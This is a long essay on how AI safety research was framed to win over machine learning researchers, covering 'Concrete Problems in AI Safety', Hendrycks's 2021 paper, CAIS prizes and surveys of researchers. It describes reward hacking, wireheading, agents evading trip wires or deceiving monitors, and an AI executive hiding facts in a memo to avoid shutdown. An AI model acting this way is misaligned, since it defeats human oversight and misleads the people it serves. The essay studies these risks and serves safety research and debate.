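The published paper fits his recollection. Its six authors came from four institutions, and they thank 29 people. These include several of the most senior people in the field, such as Jeff Dean and Peter Norvig of Google, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They also include people who were already worried about superintelligence or were funding work on it. Daniel Dewey had helped write the 2015 research agenda, Jessica Taylor worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky helped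 run Open Philanthropy, which disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisers. The paper thus had support from both communities, but its listed authors were machine learning researchers at institutions the field respected.

Olah now thinks the paper's list of problems "hasn't held up that well" and that they were not really the right ones. He still considers the paper important as a "consensus-building exercise" that established that there was something real to take seriously. That praise flatters him, since he did much of the persuading, but he had no obvious reason to volunteer the criticism in a film about his own company.

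The two judgements may be connected. Amodei said he wanted problems that would persist as systems became very powerful, while Olah recalls wanting problems that colleagues would already accept as reasonable. A problem that appears only in a very powerful system would fail Olah's test, however important it was. Researchers also tend to agree more readily on subjects with an established literature. By 2017 Amodei had told Wiblin that the paper did not discuss one important problem, the difficulty of finding out why a neural network does what it does. The paper gives this a single line among related topics, although it was Olah's speciality.

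### Reward hacking in a weak system and a powerful one

Reward hacking is the best test of Amodei's idea of a thread, because it is close to the centre of Bostrom's argument. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot want a clean office. The robot can only observe the office through its camera, so they subtract one point for every mess in view. With ten messes in view, the robot can raise its score from −10 to zero by cleaning for an hour, or in a few seconds by throwing a sheet over the messes or shutting off its camera. A system that searches for the quickest way to a high score will therefore choose the sheet or the camera, even if its software has no bugs.

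Amodei soon had a real example from OpenAI, where his colleagues had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The designers expected an agent seeking points to race. Amodei told Wiblin that the agent could instead circle in a small lagoon full of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. He concluded that small changes in a reward function can produce large changes in behaviour, and that people can look at a reward function, think they understand it, and be badly wrong.

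A designer who discovers the trick with the sheet can forbid it, but Amodei and colleagues give several reasons to expect another trick. One is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. For example, a designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. Another reason is that a reward has to come from something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it, which researchers call wireheading. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". This warning, which appears within a technical list, is about as close as the paper comes to Bostrom's fear.

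Bostrom's examples have the same structure. In one that Davis summarises, people tell a superintelligent machine to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, then uses up the resources of the universe checking its count. The people wanted some paperclips, but the goal they stated gives the machine a reason to keep checking and no instruction to stop. In another, the machine's goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was unsolved at the time, and it takes over the Earth and then the galaxy to build more computers.

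The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has much in common with Bostrom's scenarios. In both, the harm comes from a gap between what people wanted and what they specified, and it requires neither malice nor consciousness in the machine. The problem also gets worse as the system becomes more capable, because it finds more ways to exploit the gap. Amodei made the connection himself, telling Conn that if an AI system more powerful than humans had the problems in the paper, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing".

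The cleaning robot example mainly leaves out the part of the argument that explains why people can't fix the mistake. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, warned that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful", which made it crucial to give it the right motivations at the start. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, even a machine counting paperclips has reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. In the cleaning robot's office, someone can notice the sheet and rewrite the reward function. Amodei and colleagues observe that designers of today's relatively simple systems can often correct such problems as they go along without much harm. They mention a machine that blocks its own shutdown only in a parenthesis, where they call it "an interesting problem in its own right".

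"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" hints once at the harder case, in which an agent not only finds loopholes but also takes account of the people watching it. The hint comes in a discussion of "trip wires". A designer could plant a deliberate weakness in the system, monitor it, and stop the agent as soon as it exploits the weakness. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing something less obvious but still harmful.

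Bostrom might not have accepted the translation at all, since he called the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of current automation in the same 2006 paper. Amodei's strategy assumes that they overlap enough for work on one to help with the other. The boat race partly supports him, since it shows a simple agent exploiting a badly chosen reward. But it can't show whether an agent would stop its programmers from changing the rules, because the boat had no way to do that.

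A preference for experiments explains why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, since in 2016 its authors had no system capable enough to display either in a serious form. But it doesn't explain why the paper also leaves out the stakes, which could have been stated in one sentence without an experiment. On large accidents, the paper says only that the risk is "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones.

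Amodei took the larger risk seriously, at least by 2017. He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, though he disagreed with some people at Yudkowsky's institute who considered this the default outcome. He thought the odds were quite possibly better than even that the problem would become manageable as AGI approached. Olah, according to the later post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, also thinks a lot about how to make AGI safe. Together with Amodei's remark about confused researchers and Olah's about a political project, this makes it likely that the paper avoided superintelligence partly for strategic reasons. But the authors concealed little, since they cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Amodei discussed Bostrom's scenarios in a public interview two months later. They also had respectable scientific reasons for choosing the five problems,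 which did not depend on wanting to win people over.

### How people received the paper

The framing worked well on journalists. Reporters had written about killer machines when covering the 2015 letter, even though it contained nothing about them. Amodei told Conn that most of the headlines in 2016 were along the lines of "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Gizmodo's article, *Google’s AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov’s*, joked that "for some strange reason" the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot over a superintelligence that wants to enslave us. Being called boring suited researchers who wanted other engineers to take them seriously.

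Amodei described the response from AI researchers as "extremely positive" too. His best evidence was Oren Etzioni, one of the most vocal critics of AI alarm, who had told MIT Technology Review, "It's the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni had previously complained that discussions of AI's dangers were too vague for scientists and engineers to engage with, but he thought the paper's scenarios were specific enough to allow real research. His mention of "the right people" suggests that who was asking also mattered to him. He had some personal reason to be pleased, since the paper cites his 1994 call for safe autonomous agents as an early forerunner.

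But Amodei left out the other half of Etzioni's comment, "As for the right answers—time will tell". Etzioni also thought it unclear whether the experiments would prove useful in practice. He still dismissed the risk of extinction, telling GeekWire the same year that it was "just way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life than AI was to turn evil. The paper succeeded on its own terms because it won his approval for the research and was not meant to change his view of extinction risk.

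People who did share that worry also welcomed the paper. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) called it a "milestone" and said its problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Open Philanthropy recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, and said it showed what kinds of research the foundation would be most excited to fund. These readers easily saw the larger worry behind the cleaning robot example. They were also close to the project, since Krakovna had given the authors detailed feedback and Open Philanthropy was praising its own advisers.

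Reactions were more mixed among Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI, which he joined soon after the paper came out. In 2017 he told Wiblin that many people there cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He had tried to change their minds with the 2016 paper and a new one on learning from human preferences. Some told him they now saw what safety work could be, but others replied that it was ordinary machine learning and they did not see how it connected to AGI. Presenting safety work as normal research had made it harder for some readers to see why it was about safety.

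Hardly anyone seems to have opposed the work openly. Amodei told Conn that he had not met anyone who thought nobody should study unintended behaviour in AI systems. Seth Baum, a risk analyst interviewed with him, suspected that indifference was the bigger obstacle. He said that when he had raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues would listen and then tell him, "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." Because research depends on specialisation, Amodei did not mind if much of the field took that attitude, so long as enough people chose to work on the problems. He thought there had been too few a year earlier.

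## How was the approach used again after 2020?

Five years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out four safety problems for machine learning researchers and suggested experiments for each. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had been collecting ideas for the paper since about 2016. Two of his co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on "Concrete Problems", and Nicholas Carlini came from Google. Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He left most of this motivation out of the paper and then explained publicly why.

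### Four problems and what the paper leaves implicit

The paper opens with an argument that a safety engineer would make about any machine. Early in a system's development, designers make about three-quarters of the decisions that most affect its safety, according to a report for the US Department of Defense, so researchers who wait to work on safety will find unsafe choices already built in. Competition also tempts companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

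Robustness, the first problem on the list, is the ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to recognise a tilted stop sign and ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring helps people notice hazards and decide when to overrule a system. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain 70 per cent of the time, and an operator who knows this can judge how far to trust the forecast. Alignment means getting a system to pursue human values that are hard to specify. For example, a website can easily measure clicks and viewing time, but maximising them may make its users worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues first called the remaining problem "external safety" and later "systemic safety". It covers uses of machine learning that protect the people and computers around an AI system, such as finding insecure code or helping political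 leaders forecast events in a crisis.

The overlap between robustness and alignment brought the paper close to Bostrom's worry. Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers mostly assumed that the attacker could make only a tiny change to each picture. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted them to drop this assumption, since someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the image. They then applied the same reasoning to goals. Suppose a neural network has learned to score outcomes by how much people value them. Each score is the true value plus some error. A second system that searches for the highest score will tend to find outcomes where the error is large, much as an attacker finds the picture that fools a classifier. This is reward hacking, which the paper calls proxy gaming. A specialist in attacks on classifiers could start work on it without an opinion about superintelligence.

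The main text never mentions superintelligence or extinction. It defines safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and the disasters it names are familiar ones such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its technical content, though, goes further than the 2016 paper's. Hendrycks and colleagues ask researchers to detect when self-preservation and power-seeking emerge as unintended goals. They also warn that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people monitoring them, because deception can win approval. To make this sound less exotic, they cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a program was checking on them.

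Soon after the paper came out, Hendrycks gave the motives it had left out. Writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research for people who already worked on AI safety, he explained how each problem related to existential risk.

| Problem | Example or reason in the paper | Reason Hendrycks gave in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Warning the operators of a hazardous system, as in a nuclear power plant | Catching rogue or deceptive AI systems and engineered microorganisms |
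| Finding hidden functions | A face-recognition gate that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery | Avoiding a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it |
| Clarifying values | Deciding what to do if people spend most of their time talking to chatbots | Avoiding a future that permanently fixes the wrong values |
| Cybersecurity | Protecting power grids from automated attacks | Preventing the spread of powerful models, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

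Hendrycks wrote that he and his co-authors had avoided phrases such as "AGI" in order "to prevent alienating readers". They had kept existential risks implicit, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe", to prevent "needless dismissiveness". He added that he would have enjoyed discussing the subject at length. Hendrycks described his reticence as a deliberate choice, whereas strategic reticence by Amodei and Olah is inferred from later interviews.

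In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety", and the fifth discusses many of the 2021 paper's problems in terms of existential risk. Hendrycks explained there that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post's list begins with how to make systems averse to gaining power, which the 2021 paper had covered in part of a sentence, and warns that power-seeking systems "could permanently disempower humanity". Both versions were public, but a machine learning researcher was likely to encounter only the academic one.

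### Hendrycks's argument for recruiting this way

In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks argued that AI systems would be unsafe unless the many problems listed in the paper were solved. He concluded that the work needed thousands of researchers, and that more than a third of the machine learning community should be doing it. He later counted the safety papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, and found that they made up about 2 per cent of the total, so his target implied an increase of more than fifteenfold. He didn't show how he arrived at a third, and the figure is best read as an ambition. But even a much lower target would have required recruiting well beyond the few people who already worried about extinction.

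Hendrycks next argued that research agendas concerned only with AGI would not grow fast enough, because most academics considered them "a nonstarter". His evidence was mainly his own experience of the field. In the 2022 series, he and Woodside reported that many researchers rolled their eyes at talk of alignment, and that "safety" was becoming respectable only through its association with topics such as reliability. This matches the reactions to Bostrom before 2015. However, their report describes attitudes at one moment, and they noted that attitudes were shifting in industry, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted that "AGI is gonna be wild". If researchers were becoming more willing to discuss AGI, the case for leaving AGI out would weaken each year.

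Hendrycks also argued that if the community would not deal with existing risks, it would be harder to get it to deal with "less familiar and unprecedented risks". This is plausible, since a field that ships unreliable driving software is unlikely to take precautions against a machine nobody has built. But the recruitment strategy also requires researchers who take up present risks to go on to the less familiar ones, and this doesn't follow, because a researcher can spend a whole career on present problems such as misread stop signs.

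Hendrycks also concluded that people worried about AGI should stop sneering at those who worked on problems with near-term uses, and should welcome very able researchers "who do not post on internet forums" and are not part of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to find ways of doing the most good, and many had come to regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. He thought the main discussions of safety could not stay within that small community.

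Finally, he argued that safety would come from the rapid accumulation of small improvements, which a few committed people could not produce even "with the purest intentions". Machine learning had often progressed in this way. But according to the 2022 series, among papers published at twelve leading conferences in 2016, the top 1 per cent had received more than half of all citations and the bottom half under 3 per cent. If safety research is equally lopsided, recruiting a few exceptional people might achieve more than recruiting hundreds of average ones. Hendrycks and Woodside drew a similar conclusion, and wanted more of the field's top researchers to care about safety. A larger field might still help, because it is hard to predict who will be exceptional, and because citations measure influence rather than usefulness.

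### How machine learning researchers choose problems

Hendrycks said he would rather win researchers over with interesting problems than with "alignment philosophy arguments", and that he wanted safety work to bring prestige. "Pragmatic AI Safety" explains why he expected this to work. It says that machine learning researchers look for problems with a numerical measure of success. A good benchmark, a standard test with an agreed score, lets them compare methods directly and notice small gains. It also shows that somebody has reduced a vague problem to a manageable one. Researchers had long used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in this way. Few cared much about classifying cats, but methods that did well on ImageNet usually did well elsewhere.

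Hendrycks and Woodside thought curiosity came next. Researchers often prefer an interesting problem to a useful one, and top researchers are hard to recruit with money. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun still held university posts in 2022, although technology companies would have paid for more of their time. Students tend to work on whatever their supervisors have grants for. Most researchers also believe that their technology will do great good, so they dismiss complaints about its dangers, especially from people who have contributed little to the field. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advised anyone who wanted credibility to keep a high ratio of contributions to complaints.

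This account also explains why the 2021 paper took many of its examples from images and text, where there were far more people to recruit. Earlier safety researchers had concentrated on reinforcement learning, partly because an agent that acts in the world seemed the most likely source of catastrophe, but reinforcement learning was a small part of the field. By Hendrycks and Woodside's count, the main computer vision conference received about ten times as many citations as the leading robotics one.

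Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted to recruit early because people and datasets stay useful longer than methods do. New methods in machine learning regularly make old ones obsolete, so a safety technique from the late 2000s would probably have been useless by 2022. If more researchers had taken up safety in 2009, they argued, many more professors would have been working on it by 2022 and training their own students.

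The account rests largely on Hendrycks's personal impressions, but he had published in the field for years, and it fits the reception of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose specific scenarios had won over Etzioni. It also points to a weakness in the strategy: people who come for an interesting problem may leave for a more interesting one, or keep pursuing a benchmark after it no longer relates to danger. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this risk. They wanted researchers and funders who did fear extinction to keep checking that the work remained relevant, so the strategy still relied on the small community it was supposed to outgrow. They also wanted safety researchers to avoid making systems more capable in the course of their work, a risk that grows as more researchers join.

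### Prizes, a workshop and a summer course

Hendrycks put these ideas into practice through the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit he directs. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,433,000 for a workshop on robustness to attacks, prizes for competitions at NeurIPS 2022, and a fellowship for philosophers.

The competitions were based on topics from the 2021 paper. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* describes the Trojan Detection Competition, in which entrants had to detect functions deliberately hidden in a neural network. Entrants could treat this as a computer security puzzle, even if the organisers treated it as practice for detecting an AI that conceals its intentions. The Center also gave three best-paper awards at a computer vision conference for research on attacks that are visible or that designers have not anticipated, the broader kind of attack that the 2021 paper had recommended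 studying.

The Center was more open about its motives at its workshop during NeurIPS 2022. It offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their work could reduce catastrophic or existential risk. The notice *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* referred readers to the 2021 paper for an overview of the problems and to its existential-risk version for how those problems relate to extinction. Hendrycks's organisation was now paying researchers to write about a subject it had left out a year earlier to avoid alienating them. Because the prizes gave researchers a financial reason to discuss these risks, their papers are weak evidence of what they believed.

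The best participation figures come from a summer course for undergraduates that Woodside managed. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that more than 450 people applied, the Center admitted just over 100, and 63 graduated. Students learned deep learning and safety research over about ten weeks, and nearly half of the graduates spent more than 30 hours a week on it. Students could earn a $4,500 stipend, and most graduates said they would not have taken part without it. The course openly addressed the larger fear by assigning a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them consider AI safety a more important problem, and one said it had made them consider it less important.

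These results are encouraging for a demanding course, but they are little evidence of whether it could win over sceptics. The survey left out the 41 students who dropped out. Hendrycks had wanted to take safety beyond the effective altruism community, but Woodside advertised the course mainly through that community's groups and related forums, and only a small group of those admitted had no background in the movement. Woodside later thought the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk.

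In a hiring notice for the Center, Oliver Z described its goal as a world in which most machine learning researchers "are familiar with the arguments for risks from AI" and a significant proportion work on safety. The Center therefore wanted to offer researchers interesting problems and also to have them hear the arguments that the 2021 paper had left out.

### The statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the 2015 letter, which recommended research and didn't mention extinction, the statement names extinction but recommends no particular action. Its wording still serves a similar purpose. It gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone, and proposes no law, so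 people who disagreed about all of these could sign it together.

Hundreds of people signed the statement. Hinton's name came first and Yoshua Bengio's second, followed by Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran three of the leading AI companies. Stuart Russell, Bill Gates and a member of the US Congress signed, as did Hendrycks, Schulman and Steinhardt from the 2021 paper. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, whose AAAI panel had in 2009 reported overall scepticism about radical outcomes. The Center could now cite people whom researchers already admired when asking them to take extinction seriously.

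The Center for AI Safety wrote in its short introduction to the statement that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to remove that obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Common knowledge requires everyone to know that the others hold a view, and to know that the others know this too. A worried researcher who sees only papers about stop signs and hidden functions can't tell how many of their authors are also worried. Leaving the severe risks out of papers for strategic reasons may therefore have helped maintain the silence that the statement was meant to end, even if it also brought more people into the field.

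The Center for AI Safety lists the statement among its past field-building projects, beside the NeurIPS workshop and the Trojan competition, which suggests that it saw the statement as part of the same effort. The introduction doesn't present the statement as a change of strategy either. This fits Hendrycks's 2021 argument that work on familiar risks would prepare the community for stranger ones. It also fits the 2022 series, which suggested that public outreach could help so long as it didn't turn researchers against safety. But it is much harder to show that the earlier work made the statement possible. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before, and millions of people had since seen what AI could do. Many of the signatories might have been ready to sign even without the Center's earlier benchmarks and prizes.

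After naming extinction as a risk, the Center continued to recruit technical researchers. At the end of 2025, it still listed SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, among its active projects. It also offered researchers free use of a computing cluster and gave $2,000 scholarships to students who found a mentor in safety research. Alongside its technical projects, the Center listed a non-technical textbook and course that explain why many experts think further advances in AI could endanger society.

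## Which presentations of AI risk do machine learning researchers find convincing?

Hendrycks left extinction out of his 2021 paper because he expected, mainly from his own impressions of the field, that it would put machine learning researchers off. In 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, talked to large numbers of researchers about AI risk. Gates also asked a smaller group to rate texts about it. The results partly support Hendrycks. Researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field and reacted badly when someone opened with extinction. But many of them also listened to an explicit argument about dangerous AGI and accepted it. Nobody has shown that the texts researchers liked best changed what they believed or did.

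### Eight introductions to AI safety

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns had about 28 researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. Most of the introductions were short and aimed at machine learning researchers, and Gates and Burns expected these to do best.

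The researchers rated each introduction on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. For liking, 1 meant "I hated it", 4 was neutral and 7 meant "I loved it". The table ranks the introductions on each measure, with 1 as the highest rank, and those with similar ratings share a rank.

| Overall place | Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
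|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More Is Different for AI", blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2= | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", a talk by Gates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2= | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns", by Sam Bowman | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4= | "Frequent arguments about alignment", by John Schulman | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4= | "Of Myths and Moonshine", by Stuart Russell | 3 | 2 | 4 |
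| 6 | "Current work in AI Alignment", a talk by Paul Christiano | 4 | not ranked | 4 |
| 7 | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", by Ajeya Cotra | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", a talk by Joe Carlsmith | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see realism and empirical evidence rather than speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Jordan and Etzioni had made similar complaints in 2014.

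The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were at the bottom of the table, although Gates and Burns thought they were excellent and had heard the same from many effective altruists. They concluded that material that appeals to effective altruists may not persuade machine learning researchers. They recommended more short technical primers, more published papers, and more collections of problems that researchers could start on immediately. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Hendrycks's 2021 paper are collections of this kind, though neither was among the eight.

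### What the ratings can and can't show

Steinhardt's success suggests that researchers will listen to arguments about future systems as well as the failures of present ones. His introduction to *More Is Different for AI* begins with his concern about risks from future machine learning systems. The first post in the series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, argues that making AI systems larger has repeatedly changed what they can do in kind as well as degree, so people should expect further surprises, some of them dangerous. *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (Steinhardt, 2022) uses a detailed thought experiment to identify future risks. The researchers who complained about philosophy and speculation still gave their highest marks to Steinhardt, who defends thought experiments. They may have accepted his approach because he started from the history of machine learning,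 which they knew and could check.

The researchers may also have trusted Steinhardt because the introductions carried their authors' names, and he was an established machine learning researcher who had co-written "Concrete Problems". Reputation can't explain the whole ranking, though, since Schulman and Christiano had co-written the same paper and their introductions ranked in the middle and near the bottom. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text, Gates and Burns would have had to show different researchers the same text under different names.

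Gates's talk is harder to reconcile with advice to avoid mentioning catastrophe. Its first 23 minutes cover recent progress in AI, researchers' predictions about AGI, and the case for existential risk, yet it did better overall than the pieces by Schulman and Russell, even though Gates was not an AI researcher. Curiosity about colleagues' opinions may have helped, since the rest of the talk reports what machine learning researchers had said in interviews. The audience also probably knew that Gates was running the survey and would be paying them, which may have made them more generous, although Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticise.

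The differences near the top are too small to rely on. On liking, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, which is a measure of how much an average would vary from one sample to another. A commenter on the study divided the gap by its own standard error:

t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06

If researchers in general liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would turn up about 29 per cent of the time. The calculation is rough because it treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, when the same people gave both. Gates agreed that the difference was not statistically significant, and had not tested the rest of the ranking. The broad contrast between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is probably more reliable than the order of any two items next to each other in the ranking.

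Everyone also went through the material in the same order: Russell and Bowman, then Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman. Gates and Burns allowed three and a half hours for all of it. Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore came right after Steinhardt's milder one, and the contrast may have made it less convincing. Tiredness may have made Cotra and Christiano less convincing, but it can't fully explain their results, because Gates's talk was second to last and still did well.

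The biggest limitation is that Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. Readers who agreed with a text may have already held its view before reading it. Some texts are also easier to agree with than others. A sceptic who thinks extinction absurd can still accept Steinhardt's claim that larger systems will behave in surprising ways, but can't agree with Carlsmith's conclusion without giving up the scepticism. Part of Carlsmith's low agreement score therefore reflects his conclusion rather than how well he argued for it. Someone who chose recruiting material by these ratings could end up with texts that researchers enjoy because they leave out the controversial part.

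### An experiment that measured beliefs

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to measuring persuasion. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

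Three of the texts were warnings. One was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates and Burns had also used. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid and emotional account of the near future. For comparison, some participants read a WIRED article that describes a way to block malicious uses of AI and mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

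Participants were slightly more worried after reading, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Readers rated Russell's text as the most plausible and convincing, but Field could not show that it had changed their beliefs more than an article that didn't discuss AI risk.

Field suggests that experts hold firm and coherent views of what AI is that a short text won't shift. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also spent less than five minutes reading. The experiment didn't directly test the engineering framing, because the WIRED article is about people misusing AI, and nobody read anything like "Concrete Problems".

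A direct test would give one group of researchers a list of technical problems and another group the same list with the argument about extinction attached, then check months later what both groups believed and were working on. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and Field's seems to be the only experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied how AI researchers encountered the risk. Recruiting enough researchers would be possible. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 500 AI researchers responded to one of three versions of a scenario about a conscious AI model, and their answers differed sharply depending on whether the scenario lacked safeguards. Studies of the general public can't replace a test on researchers, and their results are mixed. Existential risk was the weakest theme in the message test in *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, but a talk on it made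 an audience more worried in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026).

### What happened when Gates made the argument openly

In February and March 2022, before the reading survey, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's own page, Gates drew 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came from recommendations. The interviews took an approach close to the opposite of the engineering framing. Gates asked when machines might be able to do every human job, then presented two arguments that such machines would be dangerous.

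The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended". Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, try not to exploit people, and avoid running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to turn these instructions fully into an objective function. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid.

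The other argument was that an AI would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, which follows from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In Gates's example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It needs approval from humans who want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out whatever might worry them. Of the 91 who responded, 55 again called the argument valid at some point. Most of Field's participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, and those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risk. That correlation is weak, and worried people may read more about the subject. But Gates found that most researchers would accept the argument when somebody explained it, though "Concrete Problems" had barely mentioned it.

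These figures are generous because Gates's analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid, even if they also called it invalid. At some point 58 people rejected the alignment argument, so at least 18 of the 95 must have both accepted and rejected it. Some sceptics expected normal AI development to solve the problem, or companies to catch failures in testing. Others pointed out that humans have badly aligned goals too. The most common objections to the argument about incentives were that designers would not build such a system and that people would be supervising it. One person sorted most of the answers, knowing what each interviewee had said elsewhere, and nobody systematically checked the results.

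How researchers responded depended partly on what they already believed about AGI. A later analysis, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022), found that expecting AGI to arrive at all was close to a precondition for worrying about it. An author who uses the engineering framing and never mentions AGI avoids an argument with sceptics, but also gives them no reason to reconsider their doubt that AGI will arrive.

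Responses also varied by field. About 57 per cent of the computer vision researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30 per cent of those in reinforcement learning. Each group had only about 20 people, and Gates warned against trusting the comparison. If the difference is real, it helps explain why Hendrycks, who hoped to recruit from computer vision, left the argument out.

### Starting with a technical problem

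Hobbhahn's experience suggests a compromise between silence and Gates's directness. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, in which he tried different ways of raising the subject. People were more likely to be interested when he opened with the difficulty of controlling AI systems or understanding how they work. When he opened with existential risk, they were less likely to take him seriously, and suspected him of wanting attention or of using an enormous imaginary disaster to win an argument about a tiny probability.

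Many of his conversations turned to extinction after about 30 minutes, and his poster for academic events mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans. He also thought the wording mattered. Saying that there are plausible arguments for extinction, and that experts are highly uncertain, went down much better than "We're all gonna die". He advised talking about a technical problem first and letting the other person ask where it leads.

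Hobbhahn also found that detailed arguments like Cotra's about how deep learning could go wrong "usually worked well", although Gates and Burns's readers ranked Cotra second to last. The difference may be that Hobbhahn was talking with people, so he could answer objections as they arose and skip whatever the other person already accepted. He noticed that academics took papers more seriously than blog posts, even when the papers weren't peer reviewed, and he often sent people "Concrete Problems" and Hendrycks's 2021 paper. But Steinhardt's top-rated series was a set of blog posts, so a respected author apparently doesn't need to write a paper to be taken seriously.

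Hobbhahn and Gates report different findings about senior researchers. Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, but he had spoken to only a few, and he suggested that professors might have been dismissive because he was a student. Gates found no clear effect of age, and the researchers who accepted both arguments had, on average, a higher h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. A commenter under Hobbhahn's post, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members, found conservative academics quite receptive to arguments about existential risk.

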